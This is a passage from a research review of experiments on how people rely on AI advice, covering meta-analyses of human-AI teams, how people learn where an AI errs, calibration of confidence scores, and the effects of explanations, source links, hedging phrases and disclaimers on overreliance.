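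These experiments were done before chatbots were widely used, but newer ones show a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover only generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Their system uses AI agents to find studies, extract the results and update the estimates as new papers appear. By October 26, 2026, it had gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without eight outlying experiments, the shortfall was smaller (g = −0.20). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this finding comes from comparing different studies, so dividing the work may not be the cause.

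Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, include a score for the AI alone, so the estimate of the shortfall is based on a small part of the literature. The automated extraction could also contain errors. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second AI agent found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes in another 30.

There is much less pooled evidence on clinicians using language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten eligible studies for *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, but could pool only two for diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right as clinicians without one, but the 95% interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is compatible with large harm or large benefit.

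A negative g also can't show whether people followed the AI too rarely or in the wrong cases. The hit and false-alarm rates in the ten datasets help distinguish these two problems. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar distinction within one experiment, where richer displays changed how often people followed the AI but not how well they told right advice from wrong.

### What the averages leave out

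Nine of the ten datasets used classifiers, and the tenth reduced ChatGPT's replies to "true", "false" or "unsure". The d′ of 0.43 is therefore weak evidence of how well people find one false claim in a long, fluent answer. *AutoAnalysis* covers newer systems, but it pools speed, accuracy and creative quality and doesn't measure how well people tell right advice from wrong.

Experimenters also strongly influenced how often the AI was wrong. For the beer and book datasets, researchers selected 50 reviews each so that the AI would be about as accurate as people. In the 2024 meta-analysis, 65 of the 370 results involved a simulated AI, whose errors experimenters can script. When an AI is wrong in 23% of cases, people have many chances to catch its errors. If errors are much rarer in ordinary use, accepting all of the AI's advice leads to fewer mistakes, but people may also stop looking for errors.

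The rates also depend on how researchers measured reliance. For six datasets, they compared each person's answers before and after advice, so the 34% could understate how readily people accept advice when they haven't already committed to an answer. The endoscopists gave their second answers at least two weeks after their first, so some would have changed their minds without any advice. For the other four datasets, the researchers inferred switching by comparing a group that had advice with one that didn't.

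Most participants had little chance to learn where the AI failed. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, no practice, a median of 30 cases and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. When people saw explanations of the AI's answers but got no feedback, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), although its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the contrast. Still, the people who had trouble telling right advice from wrong in the pooled data were mostly new to the system,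 and they might have learned to do better.

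## Laboratory experiments on how people form beliefs about AI errors

People can learn where an AI fails if its errors follow a simple rule and they find out after every decision whether it was right. Bansal and colleagues created these conditions in their game, in which paid crowd workers checked objects on an assembly line for defects. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Accepting its advice brought the 4-cent gain or 16-cent loss described earlier, so it was worthwhile only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Workers could instead press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned them nothing. The researchers decided at random which objects counted as defective, so workers couldn't learn to spot defects themselves and could earn money only by learning when to accept Marvin's advice.

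Each version of the game had 25 workers. The researchers then dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to filter out careless participants. This probably also removed some people who had tried to learn and failed, so the results may make learning look easier than it was.

### From "small red circles" to "small circles"

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker lost money on a small red circle and soon began rejecting Marvin's advice on small red circles. The worker kept accepting advice on small blue circles, lost money on several, and eventually learned to reject that advice too. After one more mistake on a small red circle, the worker apparently realised that colour didn't matter and made the best choice from then on. Most of the worker's mistakes came before round 45.

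The worker's first rule was too narrow and led to overreliance on small blue circles. Someone who concluded that Marvin was wrong about all small objects would have made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice about small squares. Both rules fit the first error. People can seldom tell from a single error which features of a case matter, so they need more examples, including some that the AI gets right.

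Workers earned less when the error rule had more parts. For example, they earned more when Marvin failed only on red squares than when it failed on both red squares and small circles. They also tended to earn less when the objects had more visible features, because more features mean more possible rules to consider. Bansal and colleagues conclude that two equally accurate systems can differ in how useful they are to people, depending on how easy their errors are to describe.

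The researchers also made the rule less dependable. In some versions, Marvin was wrong about only 85% or 70% of the objects the rule covered but was still right about all the others. Workers found these versions harder, but the share who made the best choice rose towards 100% as the game went on. In another version, where Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects the rule covered and 15% of the rest, the share stayed close to 50%.

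The payoffs may explain part of this failure. When Marvin was right about 85% of the objects outside the rule, accepting its advice on them earned only 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when it was always right. A worker who pressed "compute" every time therefore lost very little by not working out the rule. Real AI errors usually occur both inside and outside any short rule, but often less evenly. In the earlier tropical fever example, the AI was wrong in 8 of the 15 cases the rule covered and in only 2 of the other 85. Such a rule should be easier to learn than the one in the hardest version of the game, though nobody in the game faced that exact pattern.

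### Learning what a confidence score means

An AI's confidence scores may be too high or too low. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this. Its 200 participants watched moving dots in two colours for one second, then saw which colour an AI had judged more numerous and how confident it was. They said whether they thought the AI was right and immediately learned whether it was. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could judge the AI's answer only by its confidence score. The AI was right half the time.

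Participants worked with one of four versions of the AI. The table shows how often they judged its answers correctly in the first and last ten of 50 trials.

| Confidence score | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI is wrong) | 42% | 69% |

In an experiment that took about nine minutes, people corrected almost completely for exaggerated or understated confidence. They also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more or less trusting. With the standard score, they accepted 72% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones at first, and 90% and 18% by the end. These averages correspond to a rise from about 0.6 to 2.2 in d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart. In the pooled experiments with little or no feedback, d′ was about 0.43.

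Li and Steyvers describe what participants learned with a formula. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is how likely the participant thinks the AI is to be right, then

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c))

Here b is the person's baseline trust in the AI, and w is how strongly the person responds to the confidence score. At the start, b averaged about 0.6, so participants treated a stated confidence of 50% as if it were 65%. Among those who saw exaggerated scores, b fell to −1.9 and w rose to about 2.8. These values mean that they treated a stated confidence of about 66% as even odds. The ideal cut-off was about 75%, so they had corrected for much, but not all, of the exaggeration.

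Reversed scores were much harder to learn. In this group, 44% of participants were still no more than 60% accurate over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. By the end, these participants had learned to largely ignore the score, but they hadn't learned that it meant the opposite of what they expected.

The task made learning easier than it usually is. Participants got feedback after every answer, and the scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have been 97% accurate. Participants also had no real opinion of their own about the dots to weigh against the AI's. The experiment shows that people can learn to reinterpret an informative score, but not how they would cope with a less informative one.

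### Strong and weak reactions to errors

Early research suggested that people react too strongly to an algorithm's mistakes. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that forecasters gave too much weight to the errors of an algorithm that outperformed them, and tended to choose less accurate human forecasts. This pattern became known as algorithm aversion. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) note in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* that other researchers have reproduced it in many settings, although people sometimes prefer algorithms for tasks that seem objective.

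However, when researchers ask people for their beliefs after every answer, people revise them too little on average. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, with ten trials of each. Participants decided whether to use the AI's answer, found out whether it was right, and then said how likely they thought the AI was to be right in future.

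The researchers compared these reports with Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose someone starts with a belief p that the AI will be right, and holds it as firmly as if they had already seen S answers. After more answers, the belief should be

new belief = (S × p + number of right answers) / (S + number of answers)

For example, if p is 70% and S is 10, one wrong answer should lower the belief to 7/11, or about 64%. Participants adjusted their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule requires, which in this example would mean a drop to about 67%.

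A second analysis of the same data, *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), found that few people made half-sized revisions. After 67.3% of trials, the reported belief didn't change at all. When it did change, it moved about 95% as far as Bayes' rule requires. The 95% figure covers only the trials after which people reported a change, so it doesn't prove that they were following the rule.

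Some of the unchanged reports may be sensible rounding. By the formula, someone with a belief of 80% and an S of 10 should move only to 81.8% after a right answer, and few people would adjust a slider for that. Reports were more likely to change when the outcome was more surprising, which fits this explanation. But rounding probably doesn't explain all of the unchanged reports. Some participants never changed their reported belief within any of the three tasks, even though the feedback they saw was just as surprising as everyone else's. Their beliefs started about as far from the AI's actual accuracy as the other participants' did, but finished 29.5 percentage points away on average, compared with 21.1 points for the others.

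Participants who kept the same belief throughout a task did not have noticeably lower AI literacy scores or less interest in hard thinking. People changed their reported beliefs about as often after trials in which they used the AI's answer (30%) as after trials in which they didn't (33%). In the first analysis, people's beliefs about the AI were a better predictor of whether they would use it than their self-confidence was. Feedback that doesn't change people's beliefs about the AI will therefore probably not change how they use it. But people can also revise a belief without changing their behaviour, and neither analysis directly modelled the link between belief change and behaviour.

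People can revise their beliefs too little after seeing an error and still abandon a better forecaster too soon. Dietvorst and colleagues studied which forecaster people chose, and a small loss of confidence can be enough to reverse a close choice.

### Trivia players with AI teammates

People relied on AI fairly well when they knew the subject, had several systems to compare and competed over many questions. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two trivia tournaments for 23 experienced players. Each team had up to three people and two AI systems. On some questions, the people agreed on an answer, saw the AI systems' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

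The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. A randomly chosen AI teammate would have been right 59.4% of the time, and someone who always picked the better of the two AI answers would have been right 77.6% of the time. Teams switched from a right answer to a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of the cases where they could have, and they failed to adopt a right AI answer in 3.9%.

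These error rates are far lower than in the pooled experiments, where people accepted only about a third of right advice when they disagreed with the AI. One reason is that in about half of the cases, the teams had no answer or weren't confident in the one they had, and they then adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time. Trivia players can also often recognise a right answer they couldn't recall. Teams were right 92.4% of the time when they attributed a decision to their own knowledge of the subject, but only 52.3% of the time when they went by the AI systems' confidence scores, because the same score meant different things in different systems.

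The players also learned which AI systems were better. They knew nothing about the systems at first, but the order in which they picked them as teammates for later rounds roughly matched how well the systems performed. When the two AI teammates disagreed, the share of cases in which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament.

On other questions, an AI teammate could answer on its own and lose points for the team, but players could silence it in advance. Eight of the nine teams gained points by deciding to silence it. Only 9% of these decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, usually after the AI had already lost points for the team.

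Agreement on a wrong answer led to the teams' worst mistakes. When one AI system repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. When both AI systems gave the same wrong answer, teams that had been right at first switched to it more than 10% of the time. Teams seem to have treated agreement as independent confirmation, although people and AI systems can easily make the same mistake.

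The systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are much weaker than their replacements. The systems' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, and the question writers targeted known weaknesses of people and AI, so the players saw many errors to learn from. The players were also experts in the task, unlike someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness.

### Judging advice without seeing the right answers

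Outside games and tournaments, users often never find out whether an answer was right. The diagnosis experiment by von Felten and colleagues was closer to this situation, since its published procedure includes no feedback on individual cases. The researchers told participants that colds are extremely common, influenza is common and dengue is very rare in Europe, then had them judge 60 cases with each version of the classifier. Both versions were right in half of the cases shown, but their errors followed different patterns.

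With the balanced version, participants who were wrong at first switched to right advice 55% of the time, and those who were right at first resisted wrong advice 58% of the time. With the version skewed towards dengue, participants switched to right advice only 12% of the time and resisted wrong advice 75% of the time, so they gave up a right answer for wrong advice (25%) more often than they adopted right advice. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some participants noticed the skew and stopped relying on the system altogether, although much of its advice was still right.

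The skewed advice influenced participants even though they rejected most of it. Compared with advice from the balanced version, it doubled their odds of choosing dengue over a cold. Over time, they also chose dengue more often in their first answers, which they gave before seeing the AI's advice. The researchers interpret this as base-rate neglect, meaning that participants gave too little weight to how common each disease was.

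The experiment's design makes this result hard to interpret. The researchers created equal numbers of patients with each disease, so dengue was much more common in the experiment than participants had been told. Participants who believed dengue was rare would have rejected many correct dengue diagnoses, and those who gradually chose dengue more often might have been learning how common it was in the experiment. The experiment provides stronger evidence that a skewed error pattern disrupts reliance than it does that people adopt an AI's mistakes.

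### What one answer suggests about another

Nobody can test a chatbot on every question, so users have to generalise from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied how people do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments across 79 kinds of task, including mathematics, law and literature.

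For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. For example, a right answer about physics might affect what someone expects from an AI in mathematics but not in Japanese literature. The researchers therefore had to search for pairs that changed people's beliefs. The changes were regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to predict them from the text of the questions.

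These generalisations can make a better model less useful. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may reasonably but wrongly assume that it can also do single-variable calculus.

Suppose there are ten questions of each kind, with the payoffs from the assembly-line game. The user gives the first model only the arithmetic questions and earns 40 cents. The user gives the second model all 30 questions, of which it gets 20 right and 10 wrong, and loses 80 cents. If a wrong answer cost only 1 cent, the user would earn 70 cents with the second model, and it would be the better choice.

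Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern when they combined their predictions of people's beliefs with the actual performance of several language models. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes had minor consequences, but could do worse when the consequences were serious, because a few good answers would make people overconfident about them. The researchers calculated this result rather than observing people using the models. GPT-4, one of the most capable models at the time, is also long out of date. Participants judged an unnamed model, so the findings about how they generalise may be less dated than the performance figures.

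*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people also expected a system's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. Biswas and colleagues measured a similar effect as participants moved between tasks involving grammar, travel and pictures. Participants whose belief was ten percentage points higher at the end of one task began the next with a belief three to four points higher. Some carry-over is reasonable, because a system that is good at one thing is often good at others. Carry-over becomes a problem when the tasks have little in common or when people don't correct the starting belief quickly enough.

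### When errors on one task affect reliance on another

Erlei and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology and partner institutions, tested whether people would judge an AI separately on two tasks when they had direct evidence about both. They asked 611 people to predict how much water two invented crops needed, given the sunshine, temperature and wind. For the easy crop, participants got a hint that wind mattered a lot and temperature didn't matter, but they got no hint for the hard crop. They studied 20 examples that showed the AI's errors on each crop and made ten practice predictions with feedback. Then, in ten paid rounds, they chose whether to use their own predictions or the AI's.

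The table shows how often people used the AI for a crop on which its predictions were as good as possible. The columns differ only in how well the AI did on the other crop. The crops' needs also varied unpredictably, either by a little every time or by a lot once in a while.

| Crop and type of variation | AI accurate on both crops | AI makes systematic errors on the other crop |
|---|---|---|
| Easy crop, small constant variation | 46% | 35% |
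| Easy crop, rare large variation | 52% | 41% |
| Hard crop, small constant variation | 78% | 73% |
| Hard crop, rare large variation | 71% | 82% |

When the AI made errors on the hard crop, people used it less for the easy one, even though its predictions for the easy crop were as good as before. The results were mixed when the AI made errors on the easy crop instead. The drop from 78% to 73% was not statistically significant, but the rise from 71% to 82% was. Erlei and colleagues hadn't expected the rise. Participants in that group reported more confidence in the AI's predictions for the hard crop, perhaps because these looked good next to its errors on the easy one.

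The people who used the AI less gave up money. On the easy crop, their own predictions were off by about eight or nine units on average, compared with about three for the AI, and each unit of error reduced their pay. Even when the AI was accurate on both crops, they used it for only about half of the easy predictions.

The task was artificial, and the two crops were so similar that participants could easily have formed a single opinion of the AI's skill at irrigation. Topics that people ask chatbots about, such as grammar and medical diagnosis, have much less in common. Still, participants could see the AI's record on each crop during practice, which is far more than chatbot users normally know about an AI's performance on separate topics.

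### Human difficulty as a clue

Someone who expects an AI to find the same tasks hard as people do has more reason to worry when it fails at an easy one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that people gave an AI a lower accuracy estimate after it failed at an easy task than after it failed at a hard one. This inference can be wrong because of the "jagged frontier", meaning that an AI can fail at tasks people find easy and still do well at ones they find hard.

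Anthis and colleagues tested whether such failures also change what people do. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed once, three times or five times, either only on the simplest diagrams or only on the most complex ones. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and participants paid that price and used the tool only if they had bid at least that much. Under this procedure, people do best by bidding what they think using the tool is worth, so someone who expects a 50% chance of success should bid about 25 cents.

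Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Taken literally, these bids imply expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%, although the tool had succeeded 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. The low bids may partly reflect caution about losing money, or doubts about the instructions people had to write themselves. The small differences between the groups aren't necessarily a mistake either. Under the formula that Biswas and colleagues used, someone who gave their starting belief as much weight as ten earlier answers should lower their estimate by only half as much as the tool's success rate falls.

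Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The estimate is imprecise, though, and a penalty of about 3 cents remains possible, which is roughly how much two additional failures lowered bids. On a questionnaire, people's general expectations of AI fell slightly more after easy failures. The evidence is compatible with Dreyfuss and Raux's finding about estimates but gives little support to the idea that surprising failures drive people away from a tool.

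The diagrams may also have made the pattern of errors unusually easy to see. They appeared in roughly increasing or decreasing order of difficulty, so a participant could notice that the tool failed on all the simplest ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an AI with unusual weaknesses if they can tell what the weaknesses are. The researchers didn't vary how easy the pattern was to learn, so this remains a hypothesis.

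### Length and polish

Users also judge an answer by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), by Steyvers and colleagues, examined how explanations from three language models affected people's confidence in the answers. According to a review by Koch (2026), *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, longer explanations made the 301 participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the wording of an explanation reflected the model's own confidence, people's beliefs about the models' accuracy were closer to their actual accuracy.

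A long explanation from a human adviser can be a useful sign that they understand the subject, since people usually struggle to write at length about what they don't understand. But a language model can produce a long explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. The models in these experiments are out of date, and newer ones may explain wrong answers differently. Still, the problem arises with any model, however accurate, whose wrong answers come with explanations as long and polished as those for its right ones.

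In the trivia tournaments, Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the AI systems' explanations and checked how well each one predicted whether the answer was right and whether players chose it. A language model's judgment of whether an explanation showed a good understanding of the question predicted whether the answer was right with 76% accuracy. Players' choices were more closely related to surface features. The presence of quotations predicted their choices with 70% accuracy, and similarity in meaning between the texts predicted them with 66%.

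Explanations that tied the answer to specific evidence in the question were more likely to be right, and players were more likely to follow them. This feature was among the best predictors of both. In one round, the players abandoned an answer that one AI teammate gave with 95% confidence and switched to the other teammate's answer, given with 80% confidence, because it cited the question more precisely. The second answer was right. These are correlations from a competition between experts, so they don't prove that adding citations to an answer would help ordinary users.

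### Learning when errors are rare

Participants in these experiments saw far more errors than many users of current systems will. In the experiment with moving dots, the AI was wrong about 25 times in 50 trials. If an AI is wrong 3% of the time, a user has to see about 833 answers on average to encounter 25 errors, or about 1,667 to notice 25 if they notice only half. Someone who asks that AI 20 questions has a 54% chance of getting no wrong answers.

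Learning a failure rule takes even longer, because the user needs to see several errors of the same kind. Suppose a third of this AI's errors involve fevers after tropical travel. These errors make up 1% of its answers, so a user would need 300 answers on average to see three of them. In the assembly-line game, which had only three visible features, the worker needed several losses to get from "small red circles" to "small circles". By the time a chatbot user has seen enough errors to find a pattern, the developer may have updated the model and changed where it fails.

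A rare error may still have a large effect, since people are more likely to revise their beliefs after a surprise. But after a single error, a user can't tell whether the AI is unreliable on one disease, on all tropical diseases or on medicine in general. Most of the time, the user will see only right answers and will come to expect them. This expectation may be accurate for the tasks the user has tried, but it may carry over to other tasks. For example, someone who has used a chatbot successfully for grammar may then trust its answers about a fever more than they should.

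## Experiments with explanations, confidence displays and warnings

If people see too few errors to learn where an AI fails, a designer can try to help them judge each answer by showing something with it. Researchers have tested explanations, source links, confidence scores, hedging phrases and reminders to check. Any of these might help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, or might only make them more or less willing to accept advice overall.

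### Explanations that persuade

An explanation could help if people noticed when its reasoning made no sense. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea with 1,626 crowd workers. Some judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive, and others answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the workers, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT questions. All workers with AI help saw its answer and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted words that supported the AI's answer. For LSAT questions, the researchers wrote a short argument for the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

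On the beer reviews, workers were 82% accurate alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when an explanation was added. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. Explanations tended to make workers more accurate when the AI was right but, on the beer reviews and LSAT questions, less accurate when it was wrong. Workers became more willing to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy on the reviews was no higher even when one of the researchers improved the explanations by choosing the highlights by hand.

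The book reviews were a partial exception, since explanations raised accuracy there by about five points when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and workers learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that workers saw the AI make obvious mistakes and became warier of it.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

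On other tasks, explanations can reduce overreliance on AI. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 people in total had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

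In the first experiment, highlighting made no difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes. In the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate overall, which suggests that they weren't just rejecting more advice whether it was right or wrong. In later experiments, overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to follow, and it also fell when a correct answer paid more.

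Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and each mistake sets the user back five minutes. A user who accepts its answers unchecked then loses an average of one minute per answer. If a large maze takes three minutes to solve, solving it to check the AI isn't worthwhile, but spending 20 seconds tracing a route highlighted as an explanation is. If a small maze takes ten seconds to check with or without the explanation, the explanation doesn't make checking any easier.

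This account reconciles the two sets of results. A highlighted sentence isn't enough to tell whether a review is positive, because the reviewer may change their mind at the end. To check the AI's answer, the worker has to read the whole review, which is the same work as judging it without the AI. Checking an argument about an LSAT question likewise requires understanding the question. The explanations in these tasks gave workers a reason to agree with the AI but didn't make its answers much easier to check.

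Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. They compare a useful explanation to the solution of a mathematical puzzle, such as colouring a network of points with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a solution can take a very long time, but anyone can check one by looking at each connection once. On this view, it hardly matters whether an explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached its answer.

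Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answers. In the five cases where they did, people with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answers and confidence scores were enough to achieve this without explanations.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the studies themselves, after the results were known. One of the five successes, a trivia experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber, also seems open to dispute. Bansal and colleagues, who include Fok and Weld, had earlier listed what appears to be the same experiment among studies where the AI would have done better alone. In addition, people can't quickly verify the AI's answer in many important decisions. A judge, for example, can't confirm today whether a defendant will be re-arrested next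 year, whatever explanation the AI gives.

### Explanations, source links and contradictions in chatbot answers

Unlike the wrong answers in the maze experiments, a chatbot's wrong answers don't always have a visible flaw. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed 308 people answers to difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The answers came from a fictional chatbot called Theta, and half of them were wrong. Some were one sentence long, while others added an explanation, three source links or both. The researchers had produced this material with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine.

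Without explanations or source links, people agreed with the AI's right answers 67% of the time and its wrong answers 78% of the time. Explanations raised these rates to 78% and 83%. Source links raised agreement with right answers to 73% but lowered agreement with wrong answers to 68%, so they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly.

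The best choice between links and explanations depends on how accurate the AI is. Theta was right half the time, and people were 52.6% accurate with links alone and 47.7% with explanations alone. If they behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would be 69% accurate with links, 72% with explanations and 74% with both. Explanations would help more than links in that case because they persuade people to accept advice, and nearly all of the advice would be right.

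Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. They were still usually wrong in these cases, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Broken or irrelevant links could make things worse, because some participants said that merely seeing sources made an answer more credible.

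Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The two kinds of explanation appeared on different questions, so the questions themselves may explain some of the difference. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions also make people less likely to accept right answers.

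Explanations may also discourage follow-up questions. When Theta gave a right answer without links, 71% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if they saw no explanation, but only 28% did if they saw one. The figures for wrong answers were similar, at 65% and 28%.

### Accuracy figures and confidence scores

An accuracy figure can't help people choose between answers, but it may change how much advice they accept overall. Vasconcelos and colleagues didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was, because earlier research had found that knowing this changes how much people trust a system. People also form their own impression of accuracy from the errors they see, as the workers judging book reviews seem to have done.

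The confidence scores in Bansal and colleagues' review tasks did carry useful information about individual answers. Of the 25 beer reviews on which the AI was most confident, it got 24 right. Of the other 25, it got only 18 right. Someone who is 82% accurate alone should therefore follow the AI on the first group and their own judgement on the second. If that person is equally accurate on both groups, the expected result is

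(24 + 0.82 × 25)/50 = 89%

Workers who saw confidence scores achieved this accuracy, but that doesn't prove they followed this policy. No group saw the AI's answers without scores, so the experiment can't show how much the scores contributed.

The researchers also tried showing some workers explanations for both the AI's answer and the alternative when the AI's confidence was low. These workers agreed with the AI less often in such cases, but their final accuracy was no better than with confidence scores alone. To make a better decision, a person who doubts the AI's answer also has to be able to find a better one.

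### "I'm not sure, but"

Chatbots can also express doubt in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. One group had no AI help. The other three saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine, which were taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in 2023. Half of the answers were wrong. One of these three groups saw the answers without hedges. For another, half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for the third, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

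When the AI's answers had no hedges, people agreed with 89% of the right ones and 67% of the wrong ones. When half of the answers had first-person hedges, people agreed with 90% of the right ones and 52% of the wrong ones, and their overall accuracy rose from 64% to 73%. Impersonal hedges had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

The improvement is surprising because the researchers assigned the hedges at random. Hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than others, so people couldn't have used the hedges to pick out errors. In the first-person group, people agreed with 93% of right answers and 56% of wrong ones when there was no hedge, and with 89% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones when there was. If agreement counts as acceptance, d′ was about 1.3 in both cases, which means the hedge made people less likely to accept an answer but didn't help them tell right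 answers from wrong ones.

This group also did better than the control group on answers without hedges. Occasional hedges may have made people more careful in general, or the groups may have differed by chance, since this breakdown was exploratory and covered only eight questions. People reported searching the internet for 34% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of those without.

Even with hedges, the AI wasn't worth using in this experiment. People who worked without it were 74% accurate and finished faster than those who saw answers without hedges. First-person hedges also made people less inclined to use the system in future. With a more accurate AI, random hedges could easily reduce accuracy, because most of them would be attached to right answers. In this experiment, impersonal hedges already lowered agreement with right answers from 95% to 83%.

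Hedges could be more useful if they appeared mainly on answers that were likely to be wrong. People do respond to differences in wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". The reported rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

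Getting a model to use the right phrase is harder. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025) that reliable estimates of uncertainty are harder to compute for language models than for earlier predictive systems. In the experiment with moving dots, people learned to correct for misstated confidence, but they found out after every answer whether the AI had been right.

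### Disclaimers and highlighted doubts

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared a general disclaimer, which requires no estimate of uncertainty, with two other additions to advice from GPT-4o, a now outdated OpenAI model. The disclaimer began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". The 400 participants answered two LSAT questions and estimated how many beans were in two jars, first alone and then with advice.

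A second group saw highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability when generating them, in pink below about 61% and in red below about 37%. A word's probability can be low only because several synonyms would fit, so it doesn't measure whether a claim is true. A third group got advice that implied an answer without stating it, so participants had to work out the recommendation themselves.

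On the LSAT questions, people given plain advice switched to it 66% of the time when it was right and 56% of the time when it was wrong. With the disclaimer, the rates were 71% and 44%, which corresponds to a rise in d′ from about 0.26 to 0.70. The disclaimer was the only addition that significantly improved the ratio of the two rates. With highlighting, people switched to wrong advice significantly less often (38%). They also switched to right advice less often (52%), but that drop wasn't statistically significant.

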